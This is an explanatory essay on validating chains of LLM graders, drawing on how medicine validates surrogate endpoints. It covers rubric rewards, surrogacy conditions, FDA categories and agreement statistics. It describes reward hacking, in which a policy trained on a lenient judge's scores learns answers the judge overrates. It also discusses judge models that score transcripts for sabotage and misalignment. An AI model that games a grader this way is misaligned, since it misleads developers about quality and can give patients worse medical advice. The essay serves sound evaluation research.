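# Validating chains of AI graders: what surrogate endpoints in medicine teach

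## Stacked graders and surrogate endpoints

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, need to know whether a new version of a model gives better answers than the old one. Software can check answers that are plainly right or wrong, such as sums or code that comes with tests. Other answers have to be read and graded, and developers now give much of that work to another language model, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The grading model makes mistakes, so developers often compare its grades with those of a larger, more expensive model. If the two mostly agree, a developer may report having validated the grading, even if no person has looked at an answer.

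Medicine has faced a similar problem for longer. Drug researchers want to count deaths or strokes, but these take years to accumulate, so many trials measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, known as a *surrogate endpoint*. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have developed criteria for deciding when to trust a surrogate, and some surrogates that doctors trusted have failed badly. Much of this work, though not all, applies to chains of AI graders.

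### How a judge's score becomes a reward

Engineers call the model under training or evaluation the *policy* and the model that scores its outputs the *judge*. Suppose the policy answers medical questions, and its developer wants answers that physicians would approve of. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup built at the data company Scale AI. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the cheaper of the two judges was GPT-4o-mini.

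A single overall mark from a judge leaves everyone guessing about what the mark covers. Many developers therefore supply a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the particular question, each with a weight. The judge marks every criterion 1 if it holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. Writing $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ for the judge's mark, Mahmoud and colleagues compute the score as

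$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. (Their own datasets happened to contain only positive weights.)

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The rubric gives 5 points for warning about bleeding and 3 for advising a call to the doctor or pharmacist. It also has a criterion of weight −4 for telling the reader to stop the warfarin, and an answer that avoids this mistake earns 4 points. An answer that warns about bleeding, doesn't advise a call and doesn't tell the reader to stop the warfarin scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. If the answer ends with "take care" and a lenient judge counts that as advice to seek help, the score becomes 1, and no one will find the error unless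 they grade the answer again.

A developer can use such scores to compare two versions of the policy or to train it. In the kind of reinforcement learning Mahmoud and colleagues used, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and answers scoring below it become less likely. A score used this way is called the *reward*. The algorithm has no access to what physicians think, so it reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge overrates.

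### Why the checker is also a model

Physicians could grade the answers themselves, but it would take a very long time. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a study of AI-written clinical summaries, human evaluators averaged 600 seconds per evaluation and a model judge averaged 22. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their policy on five passes through 12,519 medical questions. At ten minutes per answer, one physician working full-time would need about five years (10,400 hours) to grade one answer per question on each pass, and the algorithm needs several. Even a one-off check takes a lot of expert labour. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, used 135 physicians in two groups to get two comparable sets of 82,500 rubric decisions.

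Trusting a model judge without checking it is not a good option either. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open models as judges of German clinical documents. When they substituted model judgments for the expert panel's, the winner changed in 41.7% of head-to-head comparisons.

A bigger model is a compromise that costs more than the judge but far less than a physician. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to grade the same answers against the same rubrics. A model or panel used this way is a *reference judge*. Some papers call it a "gold" judge, which somewhat overstates its reliability. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses "gold" for a stronger model that regrades the policy's answers every 20 training steps, but cautions that this model is not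 ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues say the same of their panel.

In a related design, the second model evaluates the first judge's verdict and reasoning instead of grading the answer afresh. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this "judge of judges" approach. Its appeal is again that it is faster and easier to scale than human review. The survey lists biases shared by the models as one of the approach's unsolved problems. The same concern applies to reference judges, because a checker that makes the same mistakes as the judge will not catch them.

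The chain in the medical example now has two *links*, one from the small judge to the panel and one from the panel to the physicians' assessment, which is the *final outcome*. Agreement between the small judge and the panel is evidence about the first link only. Some researchers leave out the middle grader. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) directly compared physicians with a judge that grades AI answers to surgical patients' questions, and found 93.1% agreement.

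### Endpoints in a drug trial

A randomised trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo. Because of this, the groups should differ systematically only in their treatment, and the difference in their results estimates the *treatment effect*. If 5 in 100 comparison patients have a stroke and 3 in 100 treated patients do, the estimated effect is two fewer strokes per 100 patients, a relative reduction of 40%. Nobody can observe this effect in a single patient, because that would require following the same person over the same years both with and without the drug.

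Stroke here is a *clinical endpoint*, a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives" (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, 2020). A surrogate endpoint should predict the benefit but is not itself the benefit (Institute for Progress, *Proxy Praxis*, 2025).

Blood pressure is a familiar surrogate endpoint. Patients take drugs to lower it because high pressure leads to strokes. Strokes are uncommon enough that trials have to be large or long to count them. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) covers 18 trials that compared blood pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment. The trials enrolled between 825 and 17,354 people each, and their average length ranged from about one to eight years. By contrast, a nurse can measure blood pressure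 in every patient at every visit. The FDA, the US drug regulator, accepts a reduction in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) in place of a reduction in strokes, which allows faster trials in smaller populations. It can accept this substitute because many earlier trials, with a range of different drugs, had shown that lowering blood pressure also lowered the risk of stroke.

DeMets and colleagues set two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture the treatment's net effect on the outcome. The second is much harder to meet, since a drug can affect the patient in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. A correlation between blood pressure and stroke would therefore not have been enough to validate blood pressure as a surrogate. Even the evidence that does support it is limited, because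 it comes from trials of antihypertensive drugs. DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate valid for one drug may not be valid for another class of drug, or even for another drug in the same class.

### The two chains side by side

Cancer trials give the closest parallel to stacked graders, because researchers there have more than one stand-in for survival to choose from.

| Drug trial | Chain of graders | Medical example |
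|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Change to the policy | A training run on medical questions |
| Patient | One output | One answer |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage | Judge's score | Rubric score from GPT-4o-mini |
| Second surrogate, such as time until the cancer progresses | Reference judge's score | Rubric score from the panel of three large models |
| Survival | Final outcome | Physicians' assessment |

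A *change* is anything a developer does to the policy, such as a new prompt or a training run. Its effect on the judge's score is the policy's average score with the change minus its average score without it. Developers have an advantage over doctors here because they can put the same question to both versions.

The parallel is also weaker because a judge's score plays no causal role in the outcome. The drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, but a physician's opinion of an answer does not depend on the mark that GPT-4o-mini gave it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, therefore treat the score and the expensive label as parallel measurements of the same response. Medical criteria about an effect passing *through* the surrogate must then be restated as claims about whether the score contains all the information about the change that bears on the outcome.

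Landesberg and Narayan were early to apply surrogate theory to judges. They use a small sample of expensive labels to test whether a judge's calibration still holds for each new policy. In their main experiment, the expensive labels also came from a model, GPT-5, at 16 times the judge's cost, so the experiment did not examine the physicians' end of the chain. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) treats each change to a product as a trial and asks whether effects on the scores predict effects on users. He and two other Spotify researchers also worked out what surrogate theory requires when a model replaces people in an experiment.

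### When a model can replace people in an experiment

Companies run randomised trials called A/B tests, in which some users see the old page, others see the new one, and the company compares their behaviour. Having a language model predict that behaviour would be quicker. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) ask when such predictions give the right treatment effect. Their model predicts people's behaviour rather than grading answers, but the statistical problem is the same.

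Let $W$ be 1 for users who get the change and 0 for the rest. Let $X$ be what the company knows about a user beforehand, $Y$ the user's real response, and $Y^*$ the model's prediction of it. We want to estimate the average treatment effect $\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the responses with and without the change. If the predictions had the same distribution as the real responses, any standard analysis would work. Persson and colleagues think this is unrealistic, and prove that two conditions that are together weaker are sufficient.

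The first is *surrogacy*, $Y \perp W \mid X, Y^*$. Once you know the prediction and the user's characteristics, learning which version the user saw tells you nothing more about the response. The second, *comparability*, says that the relation between prediction and response is the same in the new experiment as in the human data from which the researchers learned it, and that those data cover the range of cases in the new experiment. Given both, the researchers fit a calibration function on the human data,

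$$\mu(x, y^*) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x,\, Y^* = y^*],$$

apply it to the model's predictions for each version, and subtract one average from the other. The predictions may be on quite the wrong scale, since calibration corrects for that. It cannot supply an effect on people that leaves no trace in the predictions.

In the medical example, $\mu$ converts a judge's score into the rating we expect physicians to give. Surrogacy means that, for a given kind of question, answers with the same score get the same average rating from physicians, whichever version of the policy wrote them. Surrogacy fails if, for example, a training run makes the answers sound more certain than the evidence allows, and physicians rate them lower for it but the judge's scores don't drop.

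Persson and colleagues tried the method on headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They took 417 tests in which one headline posed a question and the other did not, and had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times. Real readers' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. The averaged raw predictions gave a drop of 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the model's predictions, which pulls a calibrated estimate towards zero. Averaging repeated predictions reduces this randomness. Linear calibration raised the estimated drop to 0.056 points, still significantly too small. Two more flexible methods gave 0.079 and 0.072, and based on these, Persson and colleagues write in their abstract that calibration "closes the gap". The remaining difference is within sampling error, but the estimates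 recover only about two thirds of the human effect, and 417 tests are too few to show whether the remaining gap is real.

Surrogacy is harder to check for future changes than for past ones. On past changes, researchers can check whether the calibrated predictions match the average human response in each arm of the test. A mismatch refutes surrogacy, but a match does not establish it for the next change, because nobody has yet observed how people respond to that one. If every earlier change to the medical policy altered which facts its answers included, and the new one makes it ask a clarifying question before answering, the old data contain no physician ratings of such replies at any judge score. Persson and colleagues' simulation of this problem is less persuasive than the argument, because the calibrated estimate missed by almost as much for the old treatment (0.12 on a true effect of 0.30)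 as for the novel one (0.14 on a true effect of 0.72).

The headline data were also close to a best case for the method. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the work, points out that the treatments were short, similar texts and that language models have read a great deal about what makes headlines engaging. A new layout or pricing scheme offers neither advantage. The model would save the most effort on unfamiliar changes, where its assumptions have the least support. Persson and colleagues recommend a small pilot with real users in such cases, and a larger one when the change is more novel or a wrong decision would have worse consequences.

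Persson and colleagues mention stacking only briefly. Companies mostly care about long-term results, so a model's prediction would have to stand in for a click, and the click for the long-term result. The assumptions must then hold at both steps. Persson and colleagues call this requirement stricter and harder to justify than the usual single-step one. In the medical chain, likewise, a developer who has calibrated the small judge to the panel still needs surrogacy and comparability to hold between the panel and the physicians, and further grading by the two models cannot provide evidence of either.

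## Stating what the validation is meant to show

Surrogacy and comparability are conditions on a particular score, outcome and set of experiments, so nobody can test them for a grader in general. Anyone validating a chain of graders must first write down a claim specific enough to turn out false.

The claim should name the final outcome, the class of changes it covers, the population of prompts, and the decision the score will support. A judge could track physicians' ratings well but patients' health badly. A judge that works when a developer rewords a prompt may stop working after a training run that rewarded the policy for scoring well with it. A judge that is accurate on exam questions may be less accurate on questions from worried parents. A score good enough to pick which of ten experiments deserves a closer look may be much too weak to justify releasing a model.

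Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief, that a benchmark's validity depends on the claim someone draws from it as well as on the test itself. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. In their assessment, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences, and largely fails to support a claim of general graduate-level reasoning. An agreement figure for a grader likewise supports some claims better than others.

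### The regulators' vocabulary

US drug regulators have spent years on this wording problem. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), part of the BEST resource, defines validation as establishing that a tool performs acceptably "for its intended purpose". It also defines *context of use*, a full statement of how people will use the tool and for what regulatory purpose. Under these definitions, calling a tool "validated" without giving a purpose doesn't mean much.

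BEST sorts surrogate endpoints into three categories according to the evidence behind them:

- A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. It cannot support the approval of a drug, as Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak (2022), in *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*, explain.
- A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong mechanistic or epidemiological rationale, but not enough clinical data to show that it predicts benefit. It can support accelerated approval, which usually obliges the company to run confirmatory trials afterwards.
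- A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. It can support ordinary approval without further trials of that benefit.

A surrogate is validated for a specific outcome. *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016) lists a reduction in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as validated for the small-vessel complications of diabetes, but not for diabetic patients' health in general. The usual evidence for validation is a set of randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. Observational studies alone generally cannot validate a surrogate, but the group makes an exception for some markers that lie directly in the disease pathway. For example, it accepts the absence of hepatitis C virus 12 weeks after treatment largely on observational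 evidence. A judge's score cannot qualify for this exception because it plays no causal role in the outcome.

BEST also distinguishes *analytical validation*, which establishes that a test measures accurately and precisely, from *clinical validation*, which establishes that the test identifies or predicts what people care about. Reports on AI graders often conflate the two. A laboratory can show that a cheap blood test matches an expensive one without learning whether either predicts strokes. Similarly, agreement between a small judge and a reference judge is mostly evidence for analytical validation.

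By these standards, a judge that a developer has compared only with a bigger judge is a candidate surrogate. Good agreement with physicians on individual answers is closer to epidemiological evidence, and could make the judge a "reasonably likely" surrogate. To call the judge validated, the developer would need a record of past changes in which the effect on the judge's score predicted the effect on physicians' ratings.

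Medicine does not always apply its own categories consistently. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, a summary of an expert meeting in October 2025, describes the path from "reasonably likely" to "validated" as unclear. Treatment effects on the decline in kidney filtration rate predict effects on kidney failure very well, across populations and types of treatment, yet the FDA has accepted the measure only in select settings. Cancer researchers widely use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, although its association with overall survival is often weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticises the FDA for publishing a list of accepted surrogates without the evidence that supports them. An AI developer who uses these terms should publish the evidence along with the label.

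### Why acceptance does not transfer

The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* has columns for the disease, the patient population, the type of approval and the drug's mechanism of action. The agency decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate for a new drug programme.

The FDA draws fine distinctions between surrogate endpoints for Fabry disease, an inherited disorder in which a fat called GL-3 builds up in cells. For enzyme replacement therapy, it accepts near-complete clearance of GL-3 deposits from small kidney vessels as grounds for ordinary approval. For a pharmacological chaperone, a different class of drug, a reduction in the same deposits supports only accelerated approval. Besides the drugs' mechanisms, the scoring systems also differ, and the chaperone is for patients with particular gene variants. The FDA therefore accepted two different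 combinations of measurement, patients and drug.

For osteoporosis drugs, the FDA accepts bone density as the main endpoint in men, but only after a drug has been shown to prevent new spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Bone density is then used to extend the evidence on fractures from women to men. Similarly, if physicians have confirmed that a certain kind of training run improves answers about adult medicine, a developer might reasonably use a judge's score to extend that finding to a similar set of questions. Relying on the score is harder to justify when no one has measured the final outcome of that kind of training run on any set of questions.

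Some surrogates do apply across mechanisms. The FDA marks blood pressure as "mechanism agnostic" for treating hypertension, meaning that many kinds of drug can act on it. Calling a judge mechanism agnostic would require evidence from several kinds of change, such as new prompts, better document retrieval and further training. These changes alter answers in different ways, and a judge may detect some alterations more reliably than others.

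*Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) gives recommendations for people who rely on surrogates. It was written by a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, mainly for agencies that assess whether a health system should pay for a treatment. The task force first asks users to fully define the surrogate and the outcome it replaces, for a stated population and treatment. Users should justify their choice of evidence and account for any differences between the patients and treatments in that evidence and those in the decision at hand. They should also estimate both the individual-level and the trial-level association, and carry the uncertainty through to the decision. The task force treats biological plausibility as necessary but not sufficient.

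The claim also includes the comparison treatment. Bujkiewicz and colleagues note that a surrogate may predict effects in trials against placebo but not in trials against another active drug. Likewise, a judge may reliably tell a trained medical model from its untrained starting point but choose poorly between two trained versions, whose answers differ much less. A developer who tests the judge on the first comparison and uses it for the second has changed the context of use.

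The task force sets no universal threshold. Germany's assessment agency requires a minimum correlation, while guidance for its English counterpart emphasizes predictions and their uncertainty. When data on a treatment are scarce, Bujkiewicz and colleagues suggest statistical models that use information from related drug classes but let the relationship between surrogate and final outcome vary by class. For graders, that would mean using evidence from past prompt changes to help judge a training run, without assuming that the score behaves the same way for both.

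### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg sorts claims about automated evaluation into four levels, according to the thing being compared. The medical examples here are added to his scheme.

| Level | Unit | Evidence needed | Question in the medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One model output | Labels from the judge and from people on the same outputs | Does the judge mark an answer as physicians would? |
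| Cross-system | One model | Rankings of several models by score and by people | Does the judge rank five chatbots as physicians would? |
| Unit within a trial | One user | Score and outcome measured together for each user | Given the score, does it still matter which version the user got? |
| Across trials | One change | Effects on score and outcome for many past changes | When a change raises the score, do physicians' ratings rise? |

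Judge-human agreement belongs in the first row. It might seem that a judge which is usually right about single answers must also be right about which version is better, but a small difference in how it treats the two versions can undo this. Schultzberg gives a numerical example. Suppose 63% of the old version's answers are good and 65% of the new version's are, a real improvement of two percentage points. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. It also wrongly passes 5% of the bad answers from each. The pass rates are then

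$$0.90(0.63) + 0.05(0.37) = 58.55\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.87(0.65) + 0.05(0.35) = 58.30\%,$$

so the judge shows a decline of a quarter of a point. Yet its verdicts are correct for about 92% of the old answers and 90% of the new ones, which most developers would be happy to report. Grading more answers would only make the wrong conclusion look more precise.

Cross-system evidence is closer to what a developer needs, but the models being compared often differ enormously. Ranking a leading commercial model above a small open one is much easier than detecting the effect of one training run.

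The Prentice criterion applies at the unit-within-a-trial level, which Schultzberg points out ordinary offline tests cannot naturally assess. The judge scores answers to a fixed set of test questions, while the outcome comes from users who never saw those answers. In the medical example, assessment is easier if the final outcome is physicians' ratings, because the judge and the physicians can grade the same answers, but it is hard again if the outcome is patients' health.

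Schultzberg argues that a developer needs evidence across trials to decide whether to release a change based on its score. The past changes and the new one must belong to the same class, and the developer must define that class before looking at the results. Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes and shows that, within each, effects on the score do not predict effects on users. When he pools the classes, the squared correlation between the two effects is 0.81 because the classes have different averages. A developer who defines the class as broadly as "changes to our product" could get a similar result by accident.

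### Claims in developers' own documents

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on health conversations, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers against rubrics. OpenAI checked this grader by comparing its marks with physicians' marks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer checked against one of 34 criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 averages accuracy-like scores for the "met" and "not met" labels, and 1 is perfect. Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them roughly as well as they agreed with each other.

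This large and useful study supports a claim at the output level. Agreeing with physicians as well as they agree with one another does not make the grader interchangeable with them when a developer averages over thousands of answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another, explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and that most of the variation was specific to the case. If those case-specific disagreements are largely haphazard, they will tend to cancel in an average. A model's mistakes may not cancel, because if a grader regularly gives credit for vague safety advice, averaging more answers won't remove the error.

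The result also depends on the grader and the conversations. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, indirectly checks graders on 52 English cases from the same physician data. The graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, whose agreement with each other was 0.728. In *MeditronFO* (2026), researchers rescored gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, with a different grader. The model scored 6.4 points below OpenAI's published result on the Consensus subset, but on the full benchmark their run at low reasoning effort outscored OpenAI's run at high effort. The gap varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it, and the researchers compare models only under the same grader. Even then, a change that improves answers on some criteria and worsens them on others might raise the score under one grader and lower it under another.

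OpenAI was more cautious about the grader for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare finished work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour. They then trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This is output-level evidence as well, although each judgment concerns a pair of outputs. The paper restricts the grader's use accordingly, still recommending human comparison and describing the model as not a full substitute.

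Anthropic's Bloom is a tool for measuring how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as sabotage or flattering a user's delusions. It generates scenarios, runs the model through them, and has a judge model score each transcript. To check the judge, Anthropic hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared the labels with scores from 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched the labels best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they ranked the transcripts identically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75 and GPT-5 0.47.

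These figures are output-level too. The 40 transcripts include only three or four per behaviour, too few to tell whether the judge works for sabotage. Anthropic also used the same transcripts to choose the best of 11 judges and to calculate its 0.86, so that figure is probably a little too high.

Anthropic's data illustrate why the reference judge cannot stand in for people. Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Opus 4.1, but at 0.75 with the human labels. A developer who used Sonnet 4.5 as the everyday judge and Opus 4.1 as the reference would report 0.85. With 40 transcripts the exact difference is uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect from two models made by the same company.

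A second test of Bloom comes closer to showing whether it can detect the effect of a change. Anthropic gave Claude instructions designed to produce ten odd behaviours, one at a time, and checked whether Bloom could distinguish each altered model from the normal one. It did so in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the normal model behaved that way about as often. This test supports comparisons between versions better than the 40 transcripts do, because it shows that the scores respond to deliberate changes. But most of those changes were large, and Anthropic did not compare the size of each difference with a human measurement. A developer hoping to detect a fall in sabotage from 4% to 2% would need more evidence than this.

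Such judges are already used in important decisions. Anthropic has used Petri, a related toolbox it launched in October 2025, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, a judge model scores transcripts for misaligned behaviour. If the company takes a lower score to mean that a new model misbehaves less than its predecessor, it is making a claim about the effect of a change. Evidence for that claim would be misbehaviour rates from both the judge and human reviewers across a series of earlier model versions.

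### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose the developer of the medical policy reports that "our grader agrees with a stronger grader". Almost any agreement better than chance would make this true. It names no outcome, changes, prompts or decision. A testable version, with invented numbers, might be:

> We consider training runs that start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and differ only in their training questions. We compare each run with the current policy on 500 new questions about medicines from members of the public. In at least 90% of the runs where the small judge's average score rises by at least 0.05, physicians who do not know which version wrote which answer will give the new version a higher average rating. We will use the score to decide which runs to release without physician review.

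The stronger grader is no longer part of the claim. Agreement with it might help explain why the claim holds or fails, but the release decision depends on physicians' ratings. The claim is also hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur in less than 10% of qualifying runs, the developer would need 29 such runs in a row without a failure ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$), even if physicians' average ratings contained no noise. Few developers have 29 comparable runs with physician ratings.

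Many will have to settle for a narrower claim, for example that the judge marks the current policy's answers about as reliably as a typical physician. They will then have to use the score only to find criteria the policy often misses. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives a pass mark for such a claim. Three senior physicians assessed answers to 159 items, three from each of 53 conditions, and their majority vote served as the reference. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the test does not cover any change in the policy.

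The automated grader passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. This test is better than most claims of agreement because a grader can fail it. But a smaller sample gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include the physicians' average, so a developer could make it easier for a mediocre grader to pass by checking fewer answers. Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above a minimum fixed in advance would remove that advantage.

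## Measuring agreement with a fallible reference judge

Developers often report a judge's agreement with a reference judge as a single percentage. That percentage can be high for a judge that never catches a violation, and even a better statistic measures the judge's accuracy only if the reference is accurate.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

One criterion in the medical rubric is whether an answer tells the reader to stop taking warfarin. We assume for now that we know the right label for each of 10,000 answers, and that 100 of them give this unsafe advice. A judge that marks every answer "safe" is right 99% of the time. A second judge catches 80 of the 100 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 200 safe ones, so it is right 97.8% of the time. Raw agreement therefore ranks the first judge higher, even though it catches no unsafe answers.

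Two separate numbers avoid this. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe answers that it passes. The first judge has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 100%, the second 80% and 98%. If $\pi$ is the share of answers with a violation, then

$$\text{agreement} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\times\text{specificity},$$

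and with $\pi = 0.01$, specificity gets 99% of the weight. It also helps to report how many flags are correct. For the second judge that is 80 out of 280, or 29%, which matters a lot to whoever has to read the flagged answers.

People who want one number often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judge flagged the same number of answers at random. The first judge has a kappa of 0 and the second 0.41. But kappa still depends on how common violations are. If half the answers contained violations, the second judge would have a kappa of 0.78 with the same sensitivity and specificity. A developer who tests on a set with many violations will therefore report a higher kappa than the judge would get on ordinary questions.

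This problem is worse for other reliability statistics. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated KR-20, a statistic that needs no correct labels, and got 0.5223 on a judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on error-free verdicts for the same material. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only the test material moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A developer could learn something about the test material from KR-20, but very little about the judge.

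*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses four common measures of agreement for graded scores. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations compare only rankings, so a judge that scores every answer 0.1 too high can still get a perfect 1. The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation and the interval form of Krippendorff's alpha penalise such a shift. The shift cancels out when a developer compares two versions of a policy, but it matters when an answer has to reach a pass mark.

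### What agreement says about accuracy

Now drop the assumption that we know the right labels. Let $r$ be the share of answers that the reference judge gets wrong and $d$ the share on which the two graders disagree. Let $x$ be the share on which the reference is wrong *and* the judge disagrees with it. With yes/no labels, the judge can be wrong in two ways. It can agree with a wrong reference, which happens on $r - x$ of the answers, or disagree with a correct one, which happens on $d - x$. Its error rate is therefore

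$$e = r + d - 2x.$$

The developer doesn't know $x$, but it cannot be negative and cannot be larger than either $r$ or $d$. Putting in the two extremes gives

$$|r - d| \;\le\; e \;\le\; r + d,$$

as long as $r + d$ is at most 1.

Suppose the reference is wrong on 20% of answers and the judge disagrees with it on 8%. If the judge is right every time they disagree, its error rate is 12%. If it is wrong every time, its error rate is 28%. The judge's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 88%, but it cannot be 92%, the agreement rate that most readers would take as its accuracy. Grading another million answers would not narrow this range, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the disagreement rate $d$.

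Asking physicians to settle only the disagreements is much cheaper than asking them to grade everything, and it shows which grader is better, because $e - r = d - 2x$ and the physicians' verdicts supply $x$. But it doesn't show how accurate either grader is. If the graders disagree on 80 of 1,000 answers, and the physicians side with the reference on 50 and with the judge on 30, the judge has made 20 more errors than the reference. Counting all the agreements as correct would make the judge appear 95% accurate. But if the reference is wrong on 200 answers, 170 of those errors are among the agreements, so the judge made them too and its true accuracy is 78%.

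Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that methodologists typically advise against it because the estimates are biased. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* discusses its problems in an appendix.

The other thing a developer needs to know is how far the two graders' errors coincide. Imagine two graders that are each 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

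$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If two graders that are each 90% accurate make exactly the same errors, they agree on everything. If their errors are uncorrelated, they agree 82% of the time, so agreement above 82% is a sign of shared mistakes. Their agreement is $0.82 + 0.18\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, so 92% agreement would mean a correlation of 0.56. Among several candidate judges, the one that agrees most with the reference may therefore be the most accurate, or it may just be the one whose errors are most like the reference's.

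### How medicine handles an imperfect reference

Doctors have the same difficulty when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older one. Walter and Irwig point out that treating a senior clinician's diagnosis as always correct, though tempting, biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Much the same is true when a bigger model is the reference judge for other graders.

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) distinguishes *apparent* sensitivity and specificity, measured against the reference, from the true values. One example is BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, which its maker compared with PCR, a laboratory test. In the final results, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the patients who tested positive by PCR. But PCR also misses some infections. If PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, BinaxNOW actually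 missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

The upper figure assumes the worst case, in which BinaxNOW misses every infection that PCR misses and so catches 84.6% of the 90% that PCR catches, or 76.1%. The lower figure assumes that every patient who was positive on BinaxNOW and negative on PCR was infected. The FDA had asked for an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%. The apparent sensitivity was comfortably above that threshold, while the true sensitivity was at best right at it. A developer can do the same calculation for a judge, and should do it separately for violations and safe answers, because when violations are rare, a reference can miss half of them and still have a tiny overall error rate.

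Obradović's method needs the reference's own error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, found a way to do without them. Their method gives both tests to the same people in two populations with different disease rates. Each population yields four combinations of results, and because their shares add up to 1, only three of those shares are independent. The two populations therefore provide six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. Statisticians call this a *latent-class* method because it treats each person's true condition as an unobserved class.

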